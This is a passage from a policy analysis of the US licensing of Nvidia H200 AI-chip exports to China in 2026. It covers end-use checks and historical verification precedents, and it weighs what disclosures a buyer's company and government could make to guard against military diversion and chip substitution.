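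All four named buyers are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of Chinese military companies. In AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), McGuire calls it "astonishing" that more than 30 percent of the chips sent to China went to companies on the list and questions whether Commerce conducted any serious security review.

That criticism needs two corrections. The four companies account for 31 percent of the chips approved, not of the chips sent. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026), citing Bloomberg Law, also notes that some buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences. The Pentagon added Alibaba and Baidu in June, a month after the BIS summary. But Tencent was on the list by January, so at least 17 percent of the approved chips were for a company that the Pentagon had already publicly tied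 to China's military.

These approvals did not break the rule, because the Pentagon's list is not part of it. But they show how differently two parts of the same government can treat one company. The Pentagon also reviews chip licences, so it either accepted the sale to Tencent or was overruled.

The committee also said that Nvidia's applications named possible smuggling fronts among the companies that handle chips on the way to the buyer. It cited public reports about diversion risks at three firms: Maginfra, New Matrix Information Technologies and Aivres Systems. Responding to the release, Nvidia said its approvals were "subject to strict conditions and limited volumes".

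The Commerce Department had cleared New Matrix to assemble H200 chips into servers. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, describes New Matrix as a Beijing firm with an empty office and ties to Wise Road, a blacklisted company. AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026) reports that the firm was 17 months old, that its website listed no employees, and that nobody has reported how many chips it was due to handle. Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips* describes similar findings about a second licensed firm.

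Reporters found the empty office by visiting, so BIS could have found it before approving the licence. An assembler has the chips before any cloud provider begins checking its customers. The empty office does not prove smuggling, since a young company may do its work somewhere else. The assembler's ties to a blacklisted company do not automatically disqualify it either, because BIS has suspended the rule that would extend restrictions to affiliates.

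### Pressure on the licensing staff

Also on November 19, The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, reported that Kessler had in recent months pressed BIS staff to speed up H200 approvals. Two of the three said he sometimes told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*. Stanciuc's outlet had not independently verified The Information's report, and Stanciuc's article includes no reply from Kessler.

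Commenting on the licence records, the Commerce Department said its approach followed the January rule, which "imposes significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. The statement does not address whether Kessler overrode objections.

An agency head may disagree with staff or with other departments, and the report does not show that any licence broke the rule. The report matters because the conditions leave so much to judgement. There is no fixed standard for a know-your-customer description, so its value depends on whether officials have time to question it and are free to reject it. If the report is right, some officials had less time and freedom than the rule implies.

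Officials higher up also seem to disagree. Unnamed sources in Caputo and Curi (2026, *Scoop*) say Lutnick stalled new curbs on chip sales to China that Trump had approved three times.

### From approvals to deliveries

The May records mark the approved licences "Approved, not shipped". Li (2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible when Kessler testified in mid-July, although more buyers had licences by then (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*).

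Sales then rose sharply. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips and related products from the H200's generation to China in the quarter ending October 25, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the reported price of about $27,000 each, that would be roughly 90,000 H200s, or fewer if the total includes other equipment. That number is about a tenth of what BIS had approved by May, but more than four times the roughly 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August.

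Chips can be sold without being put to use. Stanciuc reports that H200s were piling up in Hong Kong in November because Beijing was holding back import approvals. Hong Kong is one of the few places that suit both governments. American export rules treat it as part of China, so a licence can cover chips sent there. James puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, and Beijing wants most of these to stay outside the mainland. Neither the PLA nor anyone else can use the chips while they are in storage, but stored chips are easier to resell quietly than chips running in a data centre.

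On November 17, Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Nvidia announced a board committee on national security and export controls the same day, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The licensing rule remains in force. AMD has said only that it complies with export laws.

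The conditions have had only a short trial, because large deliveries lasted about three months and an unknown share of the chips never reached a data centre. No public evidence shows the PLA using a licensed H200, although the two that Northwestern Polytechnical University bought in October might have come from licensed sales. If they did, somebody broke the ban on supplying organisations on the Entity List. No other violations are known, but that is only mildly reassuring, because researchers needed years of procurement records to document the PLA's earlier purchases.

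### Tighter rules and a bill in Congress

BIS issued its remote-access rule on November 16, and it took effect three days later. The Institute for Security and Technology had warned in February that cloud access was "a path of least resistance" for organisations that could not buy chips. The new rule restricts cloud access only for large customers, because its threshold is 12 million TPP per data centre.

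The rule would do little about rentals of the size that military-linked users have sought. Each server that Northwestern Polytechnical rented had eight H200s, with a combined TPP of about 126,000, or 1 percent of the threshold. A data centre abroad could rent eight H200s to each of more than 90 customers without crossing it. The rule therefore protects the American lead in training large models much more than it restricts the PLA.

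Congress has been trying to take some of the decisions away from the Commerce Department. Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in December 2025, after Trump announced the H200 sales. Under the bill, two committees, House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking, could spend 30 days examining a chip licence and could then block it, according to Reuters' *House GOP Pushes Bill to Control AI Chip Shipments to China* (2026). David Sacks, then the White House's lead on AI, opposed the bill. The House committee still approved it in January by 42 votes to 2, including a two-year ban on selling Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026).

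Two other parts of the bill relate more directly to military use. The bill would require a licence to transfer certain chips within a country as well as to export them, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). A Chinese company would then need American permission by law to pass its H200s to another, though BIS could enforce this only if it found out about the transfer. W.Media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* explains that the bill would also write the January rule's security provisions into law. That would partly address CNAS's complaint that the administration can drop those provisions at will.

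In July, lawmakers moved to add the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. They paired it with the Chip Security Act, on tracking chips after sale, and the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment. Beijing objected that the measures threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

The effort gained momentum in November, when Huang's resignation drew attention to Nvidia's business in China. On December 8, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which included three chip measures and could go to a House vote that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). A Swedish report, Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), identifies the measures as the same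 three acts. On December 9, the bill still needed final votes in both chambers.

If the 30-day review becomes law as the committee approved it, lawmakers could stop a licence like Tencent's before any chips ship. They would see who the buyer was and how many chips it wanted, but to judge whether the PLA might use them, they would still depend largely on the same certifications that BIS receives now.

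## What did governments disclose in earlier sales of sensitive technology?

Under the January 2026 rule, every assurance about an H200 comes from a company. In several earlier sales, the buyer's government also gave assurances, and sometimes it let American officials visit to check them. In writing, the governments usually disclosed only the user's name and purpose. The value of their assurances depended mainly on what the officials could see during visits.

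### A supercomputer for the monsoon

In 1987 the Reagan administration agreed to sell India a Cray X-MP/14 supercomputer to forecast the monsoon. India had tested a nuclear device in 1974 and had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the computer could also help design a bomb. The administration refused India's request for a more powerful model and attached safeguards to the weaker one. India had to keep it at a weather centre in New Delhi, use it for civilian work, and accept outside supervision and limits on who could log in. No evidence emerged that India diverted the computer to other uses.

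This sale was about as easy to supervise as a computer sale can be. It involved one machine in one building, and weather forecasts run to a timetable, so a strange program would have stood out. The safeguards covered what the computer did as well as where it was. They also had a drawback that supporters of the H200 sales would recognise. After the refusal, India started its own supercomputer programme in 1988 and had a working machine, the PARAM, by 1991.

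### Computers for China

China bought many more American computers, with much less supervision. From 1996, American companies could sell mid-range models to civilian customers there without a licence, and had to decide for themselves which customers were civilian. In 1997, American officials learned that a Sun Microsystems computer, sold through a Hong Kong dealer for civilian research, was at a military institute in Changsha. The American government complained, and China returned the computer that year. The institute was tied to the National University of Defense Technology, which has since ordered a 474-node cluster.

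Congress responded in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 1998, which required the Commerce Department to check every computer above a set speed after it arrived in China, India, Russia or any of dozens of other countries. But the law could not make China let American officials inspect the computers, and regular checks there began only after President Clinton's summit in Beijing in June 1998. In October 2000 the Commerce Department announced its 100th check in China and called it a good sign of cooperation. By April 2002 about 700 checks were still outstanding, which would have taken around 16 years to clear at the pace of the first hundred.

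A House committee chaired by Christopher Cox had already attacked the arrangement in the Cox Report, declassified in May 1999. The committee complained that Beijing treated American requests for visits as non-binding and decided for itself when they could happen. It wanted American inspectors to be able to visit computers without notice, and wanted Washington to restrict computer exports if China refused. The demand was reasonable, because an owner who had misused a computer could delete files with a few days' warning, but China has never publicly accepted it.

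### What the visits proved

*Export Controls* (2004), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examines what officials did on these visits. It covers 7,680 licences that Commerce approved between 2000 and 2002 for 14 "countries of concern", with China the largest recipient. Nearly all the licences carried conditions. Commerce made 428 checks, enough to cover about 6 percent of the licences, and rated 82 percent of the checks favourable.

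Many of the favourable ratings were unreliable. In 62 cases, more than one in six of the favourable results, the agents had not seen the goods. In 57 cases they had visited only the importer's office, not the user's. An importer in Russia, for example, got a favourable rating even though all but one of its thermal cameras were elsewhere. GAO staff also visited or spoke to 25 companies that Commerce had checked. Nine said the officials had never asked about the licence conditions, and only five had a copy of them.

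Most of the agents who replied to a survey had no training in electronics, telecommunications or information security. A visit could establish more when the Commerce Department prepared for it. In February 2003, the department gave a team of engineers a day's training on some chipmaking tools before sending them to China. The engineers examined the equipment there and found that the company had followed the conditions.

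Commerce objected that GAO expected too much of the visits. It said that a check is valid "at one point in time" and cannot guarantee what happens afterwards. It also said that a bad result could lead officials to refuse later licences, and gave an example. This is a fair defence of using the visits as one source of information among several, but a weak defence of a sale whose safety depends on them, because a buyer could use a computer to forecast the weather on the day of the visit and to model a warhead the next day.

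### The 2004 understanding

In April 2004 the two commerce ministries agreed on an End-Use Visit Understanding. Its text is classified, but the official summary, *JCCT outcomes and signing descriptions* (2004), describes it as a set of procedures for visits and a way to raise problems. *China Cooperating on Verifying Technology Exports, Official Says* (2004) reports that six months later Kenneth Juster, then the head of BIS, told reporters that American teams were meeting no resistance and had found no diversions. Those visits followed an agreed schedule, so finding no diversions in six months is weak evidence that there was no misuse.

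Juster also said that countries that gave American officials the access they needed for the visits would get more flexible licensing than countries that made access difficult. India is a better example of this than China. It had turned Commerce's agents away from some sites, but in May 2003 it let them into every facility they asked to see. By late 2004 Washington had loosened its controls on exports for India's civilian space programme and for power plants at its inspected nuclear sites, in return for wider Indian commitments to help stop the spread of weapons.

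Control of the visits soon became an issue again with China. In 2007 BIS created a "validated end-user" programme that let trusted Chinese companies receive certain goods without individual licences if they accepted on-site reviews. That October, China's commerce ministry forbade Chinese organisations to host foreign officials for export-control inquiries without its permission. GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) recommended suspending the programme until the two governments agreed on how to carry out the reviews. Commerce disagreed, arguing that the 2004 understanding already covered all export-control inspections in China. BIS revoked the Chinese authorisations in September 2025.

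If Commerce's reading is right, the understanding also covers AI chips, since neither government appears to have cancelled it. But if the 2007 order still holds, an H200 buyer such as Tencent could agree in advance to admit an American inspector and still need the ministry's permission at the time of the visit.

### The Chinese ministry's statement

The ministry also has a part to play before the goods are shipped. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement* rule, known as 15 CFR 748.10, many applications to export to China need a document with the ministry's signature and seal. It has to give:

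- the names of the importer and exporter
- the end user and end use
- a description of the goods, with their quantity and value
- the importer's signature and the date.

The requirement applies to any computer that needs a licence for China, and to orders worth more than $50,000 of other listed goods that need a licence. Two H200s would cost more than that, so apart from a few exceptions, every commercial order for the mainland should need a statement. The International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide* still includes the requirement. No statement for an H200 sale is public, so outsiders cannot tell how precisely the ministry describes the use.

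A statement as brief as "Tencent, for cloud computing" could meet the rule, because it names an end user and an end use, but it would disclose very little. The ministry does not have to list the cloud customers, declare that the PLA will not use the chips, or report later if the chips are moved. The statement may be useful mainly because it makes an inspection possible. GAO found that the 2004 understanding requires a statement for the goods that American officials want to inspect. In 2008 the US Commerce Department had to ask its validated end-users to obtain statements that its own programme did not require, and some of their suppliers kept using ordinary licences to avoid the extra work.

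The Chinese government does not have to put anything in writing if the licence names Hong Kong as the destination. This exemption once made sense, because in 2003 the Hong Kong authorities let American officials check whatever they liked without notice. It matters more now that H200s have been accumulating there.

### A penalty for blocked visits

By 2022 American officials were again having trouble carrying out checks in China. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Imposes Sweeping Semiconductor Export Controls on China* refers to reports that the Chinese government persistently refused to schedule them on time. On October 7, 2022, the day it announced the first broad chip controls, BIS set a timetable for penalties. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on its Unverified List, which warns exporters and restricts what they may send without a licence. After another 60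 days, BIS can move the company to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* notes that for companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60-day period began on October 7.

BIS added 31 Chinese organisations to the Unverified List at once, including the memory-chip maker YMTC, and removed nine that it had verified. JD Supra's *BIS Announces New End-Use Check Policy* points out that a company can suffer under this policy even if it is willing to admit inspectors. But the policy gives Beijing a reason to cooperate, because a Chinese firm may lose its American supplies each time Beijing refuses an inspection.

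The number of checks rose soon after the new policy. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) counts the post-shipment checks that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong. The federal fiscal year begins in October, so the policy came in the first week of fiscal 2023.

| Fiscal year | Checks approved |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 84 |
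| 2021 | 84 |
| 2022 | 62 |
| 2023 | 238 |
| 2024 | 174 |

The threat probably helped, but so did the lifting of China's pandemic restrictions in the winter of 2022–23, which made any kind of visit easier. The figures also combine the mainland with Hong Kong and cover all kinds of goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security has not published a later figure for China. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 gives only a worldwide total of 1,786 post-shipment checks.

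A 2025 law requires yearly reports to two congressional committees on licences and end-use checks, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress*. But it covers only buyers on the Entity List or BIS's list of military end users, and the January 2026 rule bars both groups from buying H200s. The law therefore doesn't require figures on end-use checks at the companies that are allowed to buy them.

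The Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General criticized US officials rather than the Chinese government. Of the 642 checks that BIS approved over the five years, 99 were still open in its records, some of them years later. Officials had never carried out 23 of these. In 13 other cases, the check had gone badly or could not be completed, but BIS had not added the Chinese parties to its watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations but rejected the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, saying that end-use checks are only one of its tools.

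The auditors also found that BIS checks fewer than 1 percent of exports to China and Hong Kong. The actual figure is about one in 14,600, but this understates the coverage because most exports are ordinary goods that nobody needs to inspect. The share of sensitive shipments that BIS checks would be a more useful measure, but it is not public.

### Why uranium is easier to count

Civil nuclear trade has the most developed system for checking a government's promises. A country that has given up nuclear weapons declares its nuclear sites and material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and reports what enters and leaves each site. Inspectors check these records by counting and weighing fuel and taking samples, and they leave seals and cameras to monitor the site between visits.

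The international inspection system grew partly out of failures. The plutonium for India's 1974 test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States, on the understanding that India would use them for peaceful purposes. India called the explosion peaceful, and its promise was vague enough to make that arguable. It had also never agreed to international inspections of the reactor. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme alongside the sites it had declared, and the IAEA then sought wider rights to look for undeclared sites.

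AI chips differ from nuclear material in ways that make counting them less informative.

| | Nuclear material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | Roughly a bomb's worth: 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kg of plutonium | No agreed amount; one PLA laboratory asked for 16 chips |
| Steps before military use | Reactor fuel needs enrichment or reprocessing | The user loads different software |
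| Does misuse require moving it? | Usually | No, a military user can log in remotely |
| Traces of misuse | Missing weight, broken seals, telltale particles | Computer logs, which the owner keeps |

The biggest difference between reactor fuel and AI chips is that chips can be used remotely. Confirming that all the fuel is in the reactor rules out its use in a bomb, but the PLA could be using some of Tencent's H200s even if all of them are in the company's data centre.

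Inspectors can still count AI chips to settle the narrower question of whether the buyer has kept them. Each chip has a serial number, and large numbers of them sit in buildings that use a lot of electricity. An inspector with the shipping records could find out whether a buyer had resold 5,000 H200s. Checks on the chips' location might provide some of this information without a visit.

When the United States reopened civil nuclear trade with India in 2008, critics objected that imported fuel would let India save its own scarce uranium for weapons. That objection would stand even if inspectors accounted for every imported kilogram. The same objection applies to chip sales when an H200 frees a Huawei chip for the PLA.

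As a recognised nuclear-armed state, China chooses which civilian sites to offer to the IAEA, unlike countries that have given up nuclear weapons. Asking it to declare its data centres and admit inspectors would therefore demand more openness than it has had to accept for its reactors.

### The same tests for H200s

Washington could be fairly confident about the Cray because it was a single machine that stayed in one place. The H200 sales are much larger, but BIS had approved only 21 applications by May 2026. BIS made 174 checks in 2024, and a quarter of that number would allow two visits for each application. A large buyer may spread its chips over several data centres, so two visits would not cover everything, but they would make large-scale resale risky. Chips still waiting in Hong Kong are harder to supervise.

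The right to visit is weaker. American officials can request a visit through a set procedure, but the Chinese ministry can refuse or not reply. The Americans also have nothing like the supervision that India accepted for the Cray, which covered the programs as well as the machine. Supervisors could follow the Cray's work because it was one computer doing one job, whereas a cloud company runs many jobs for many customers. An American official who asked to see them all would be reading the private business of much of China's technology industry.

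The penalty for refusal is an Entity Listing, which would normally end a company's licensed supply of American chips. But Tencent and Alibaba are among China's largest companies, and a president who wanted good relations with Beijing might not allow either to be listed. The two 60-day periods would also give a buyer about four months to move chips or delete records. The threat of listing is weaker still now that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s.

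## What would the buyer's government have to disclose?

American officials need three kinds of information to judge whether an H200 sale would help the PLA. They need information about the chips, to detect diversion, and about the buyer's other business, to learn whether it builds software for the military. They also need information about China's total chip supply, to learn whether the PLA gets more Chinese chips because civilians have American ones.

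The disclosures therefore fall into chip, company and national levels. Companies can make most of the chip-level disclosures and some of the company-level ones. Only China's government can make the national ones, and these are the only disclosures that address substitution, because substitution leaves every imported chip where the licence says it should be.

### Published models

American officials already ask data centres in other countries many of these questions. Since October 2024, BIS has let data centres abroad apply to its validated end-user programme. BIS's *Supplement No. 8 to Part 748* requires applicants to disclose their owners and subsidiaries, the address of every site, their current and potential customers, and the amount of compute that each use needs. Applicants must also describe their business with military bodies and firms on the Entity List, and agree to on-site reviews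 by American officials.

The scheme's guidelines, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748*, exclude data centres in Macau and a group of countries that includes China. Applicants must also plan to keep Chinese equipment out of their data centres. But BIS can attach its own terms to an H200 licence, so it could ask Chinese buyers the same questions.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose wider declarations. Organisations with thousands of AI chips would declare their chips and what they use them for. The researchers suggest that if Washington could check how buyers used exported chips, it could meet its security aims without banning sales to whole countries.

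Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) go further in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They want the United States and China to locate existing chips through compulsory reporting, supply-chain tracking and challenge inspections, which one side can demand at a site it suspects. Their aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, but a chip register that included military sites would also show how much compute a military had.

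### The list

The first three rows below largely follow BIS's form, and the sixth is adapted from Scher and colleagues' idea of a register. The other rows, the three levels and the interpretations of a refusal are inferences from how diversion and substitution work.

| Level | What to disclose | Worry it answers | Who holds the information | What a refusal would imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | Final owners and sites of the imported chips | Diversion by resale | The buyer | Probable trouble, since an honest buyer has little reason to refuse |
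| Chip | Everyone who rents time on them | Diversion through remote access | The cloud provider, unless a tenant is a front | Probable trouble if the tenant is large |
| Company | Contracts with the military or security services | The buyer works for the PLA and may give it access | The company and its military customer | Secret contracts may exist |
| Company | Laws or orders that let the state requisition compute | The state takes over the chips after delivery | Anyone can read the laws; the government and the company know of any orders | The state may already have a claim on the chips |
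| Company | Military use of models trained on the imports | The PLA benefits without using the chips | The developer knows its customers; only the PLA knows what it has downloaded | Little if the model is public, more if the developer built it for one customer |
| National | The military's total compute and its sources | Substitution: how much more the PLA could want | The government | Very little, since most armed forces would refuse |
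| National | Domestic chip output going to the military, before and after the sale | Substitution: whether the PLA's supply grew | The government; each chipmaker knows a part | Little about intentions, but the seller has to allow for a swap |

### What companies can answer

A buyer such as Tencent could give BIS the serial number and address of every H200 it receives. It could also keep its list of tenants up to date, which the January rule does not require. At the chip level, the Chinese government could add to this mainly by identifying tenants that are fronts for the PLA.

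Companies know about their own defence contracts but may be unable to discuss them. CNAS calls it unrealistic to expect a company like Alibaba to report customers against the Communist Party's wishes, because Chinese law requires firms to assist the military and national security bodies. The April draft of China's revised mobilisation law, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), would also require every organisation to protect any state secrets it learned through mobilisation work. BIS's form excuses applicants from listing customers where there is a "legal prohibition", and a Chinese company could often claim one. So to learn about military contracts, Washington mainly needs Beijing to let the companies answer.

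China's power to requisition compute is already public knowledge. In *China's National Defense Mobilization System* (2024), Thorne, an analyst at Recorded Future, told a congressional commission that China's authorities could requisition privately owned resources in a crisis. China's revised defence mobilisation law took effect on October 1, 2026. According to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026), it provides for the "requisition and expropriation of civilian resources and compensation". It allows mobilisation in response to threats to China's "development interests" as well as its sovereignty and territory.

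Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* cites an Institute for the Study of War briefing, which says that "expropriation" implies broader control over firms and their assets than the "requisition" in the 2010 law. Those who refuse or delay could face fines, according to Onlinekhabar's *China's new defence law allows mobilisation of civilian resources during war*. The United States can also direct private industry in an emergency under its Defense Production Act, so having such a law is a poor reason to single China out. American officials would learn more if they were told whether an order already covers a particular buyer's data centres. The company might know, but it would need Beijing's permission to tell them.

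A developer can list the military customers that pay for its models, but not the PLA units that download a published model. The state may also have a claim on unpublished models. Hoffman reports in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization* that companies have duties to stockpile goods and supply them first to the state, and that the April draft extended these duties to data and software. Hoffman concludes that Chinese law treats a model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as "a mobilizable asset".

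### What only the government can answer

No company can say how much compute the PLA has. Huawei knows where it ships its Ascend chips, but a military unit may buy them inside another firm's servers, or also use chips from Cambricon or Hygon. To get a total, someone has to combine the figures from all these sources.

The Chinese state is building systems that could help with the civilian part of the count. Hoffman says the draft mobilisation law aimed to give planners real-time data on available resources. *算力互联互通行动计划*, a government plan for linking the country's compute, calls for national, regional and industry platforms by 2026. These platforms are meant to assign common identifiers to publicly available compute and connect the compute that leading companies offer.

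*织就算力一张网* (2026), a Chinese newspaper feature, describes one such hub in Zhengzhou, which has tens of thousands of Chinese AI chips and handles work from Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. Cao Zhiguang, an executive at Sugon, which operates the hub, says that better scheduling across centres raised use of the network from under 50 percent to full capacity. Such a network would probably keep records of who used which chips. It would also make substitution easier, because the state could free a building full of Ascend chips for the PLA by moving the civilian jobs elsewhere.

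The PLA's closed computers are presumably not on the network. A civilian ministry could therefore know the national supply fairly well and still need the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, to disclose the military's share.

Even if the government reported honestly, its figures would need careful interpretation. Suppose China makes 1 million AI chips in the year before a sale and the PLA takes 30,000 of them, or 3 percent. The next year, China makes 1.5 million and the PLA takes 60,000, or 4 percent. At a 3 percent share, the PLA would have received 45,000, so growth in output explains half of the increase. The other 15,000 chips could be the result of substitution, or the PLA could have planned to buy them anyway.

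To separate the two, Beijing would have to declare the PLA's planned purchases before the sale. It could inflate the plan to leave room for a swap, but American officials would see the larger number before approving the sale.

### How to read a refusal

A refusal to answer is evidence of diversion only if an honest buyer would probably have answered. If one in ten honest buyers would refuse to say where their chips were, compared with six in ten of those diverting them, a refusal would multiply the odds of diversion by six.

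Now suppose that all governments planning to shift chips would refuse to reveal their military's compute, but so would nine in ten of those with no such plan. A refusal would then raise the odds that a government plans a shift by only a ninth. These numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic, because armed forces everywhere keep such figures secret, while cloud companies routinely tell suppliers where to deliver.

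American officials should treat a missing address as a reason to refuse the licence. If national figures are missing, officials remain about as uncertain as before, so they should allow fewer chips to be sold.

### An invented licence application

A Chinese cloud company asks for 100,000 H200s, more than Washington had approved for Alibaba by May 2026 but fewer than for Tencent. It plans to use 60,000 for its own models and rent out the rest. It already owns 50,000 Ascends and has ordered 30,000 more. It also has a contract to provide a PLA logistics office with document-summarising software, which runs on 800 Ascends in the office's own building.

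| Question | Supports approval | Supports a smaller sale | Supports refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where will the chips be, and who will own them? | At four named civilian sites, all owned by the company | Two sites are ready and two are unfinished | The company won't name a site, or one is on a military base |
| Who will rent them? | Named tenants, with regular updates | The company can name tenants for only half of the rented chips | A large tenant is a front for a PLA institute |
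| What does the defence contract cover? | Only the document software, on the 800 Ascends | The office may later move the software to the company's cloud, on Ascends only | The PLA gets priority on the whole cloud |
| Can the state take the chips? | No order covers them, and Beijing will report any new one | Beijing won't say whether an order exists | An order already reserves some of the new capacity |
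| Will the military use the resulting models? | The company has no plans to supply them to the PLA | The PLA may buy the company's general-purpose model | The company will train a weapons model on the H200s |
| How much compute does the PLA have, and how much of China's chip output will it get? | Enough for its declared plans, and the sale doesn't change its share | Beijing gives no figures | The PLA will take the 30,000 Ascends that the company no longer needs |

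The defence contract should not settle the matter by itself. BIS would first have to decide whether the contract makes the company a military end user. A contract to maintain missile software probably would, but a contract to summarise supply documents is less clear. A company with no defence work could also free up just as many Ascend chips.

Suppose the company gives good answers and Beijing refuses to discuss the PLA's compute. BIS could then limit the sale to a size it could accept even if a swap took place:

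**Largest sale = acceptable number of extra Ascends for the PLA × 0.6 ÷ share of freed Ascends that the PLA gets**

The 0.6 is the ratio of an average Ascend's computing power to an H200's. If BIS could accept the PLA gaining 10,000 Ascends, and assumed that every H200 freed Ascends and that the PLA got all of them, it would license only 6,000 H200s. If the PLA got one in five of the freed Ascends, the limit would be 30,000 H200s. If it got one in 20, the limit would be 120,000, enough to fill the company's whole order.

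The result depends heavily on a share that nobody outside China's government can document. It is probably low, because companies short of compute keep their old chips. But a cautious official cannot assume that, so this one buyer could get up to 94,000 fewer chips if Beijing doesn't disclose the figure.

The calculation also shows why the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) should not ask about national allocation one licence at a time. The 10,000 Ascends are the most BIS could accept from all sales combined, and 21 licences of 6,000 chips each would far exceed that. BIS expected the January rule to add about 100 applications a year. Beijing could make one national declaration each year, and BIS could divide the resulting limit among the buyers.

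### False declarations and staged delivery

McGuire complains that exporters risk little by lying on their certifications if nobody can prove the lie. This applies even more to a foreign government, because BIS cannot prosecute it.

More specific declarations would help a little. A declaration of "no military use" is hard to disprove, but a declaration that 20,000 chips with listed serial numbers are at a certain address would be disproved if even one of them turned up somewhere else.

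BIS could also split the 100,000 chips into five batches of 20,000 and release each batch only after the company had updated its declaration and BIS had found no serious problem. As with a new licence, BIS could hold back a batch on suspicion alone.

Suppose the company considers passing 2,000 H200s to the PLA, and BIS has a 10 percent chance of noticing and stopping further deliveries.

| Batches delivered | Chips still to come | Expected loss from cheating |
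|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80,000 | 8,000 |
| 2 | 60,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 4,000 |
| 4 | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

Early on, the company risks losing four times as many chips as it would divert. After the fourth batch, it risks losing only as many as it would divert, and after the fifth it has no more chips to lose unless it hopes for another licence. The calculation also assumes that the PLA values an H200 no more than the company does. If the government orders the diversion for an urgent military project, the government may accept the loss.

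Baker and colleagues suggest a graded response when the evidence is ambiguous. The inspecting side would first ask for clarification, then investigate, then demand closer checks at a particular site, and only later call for a temporary shutdown or impose a partial penalty. Holding back one batch of chips would fit well into this scale, and it is a more believable threat than putting Tencent on the Entity List.

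They also suggest making the host government responsible for reporting violations on its territory, on the grounds that it should notice them before outsiders do. If American officials then found diverted H200s that Beijing had not reported, they could treat its silence as a sign of complicity. That inference would be fair for 5,000 missing chips but not for a university's rented server, which Beijing could easily have overlooked.

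Staged delivery does much less to protect against a false national declaration. If Beijing reported that the PLA had received 30,000 Chinese chips when the true figure was 60,000, all the H200s would still be where they should be, and BIS would have no obvious reason to stop the next batch. Unless BIS can check the figure independently, it should not allow a larger sale because of it, since a government would then get more chips by lying than by refusing to answer.

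### Selective declarations

A government can also mislead by accurately listing every civilian data centre but leaving out a military one. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy and completeness of a declaration as separate problems.

Declaring a baseline before the first H200 delivery would make some omissions easier to spot. The invented company would have to report its 50,000 Ascends and the 30,000 on order. If it later had 40,000 Ascends and none on order, it would have to explain what happened to the other 40,000. They might have gone to another civilian company, but BIS would know which chips to ask about.

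A baseline does not reveal what it omits, so if Beijing never declared a PLA data centre, nobody would notice when it was filled with Ascend chips. Small uses could also go undetected, because the proposal by Baker and colleagues covers thousands of chips running for months, and one PLA laboratory asked for only 16. BIS could require declarations about smaller users of the H200s, but it could hardly expect China to list every small group of chips in the country.

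### Declarations that reveal targets

A complete and honest declaration could be dangerous for China. In a war over Taiwan, the United States could pick targets to bomb or hack from a list of data centres the PLA uses. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could use such declarations for targeting. They reply that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk, and that deterrence and protective shielding could reduce the danger.

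The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the Soviet Union got the same information in return. In a chip sale, only the buyer would disclose information. Chinese scholars have already objected to this kind of arrangement in a Fudan University commentary, which called the company reviews in an American draft rule for worldwide chip sales a "largely one-way transparency requirement" that would expose sensitive commercial information. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft in March, according to Reuters' *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (2026).

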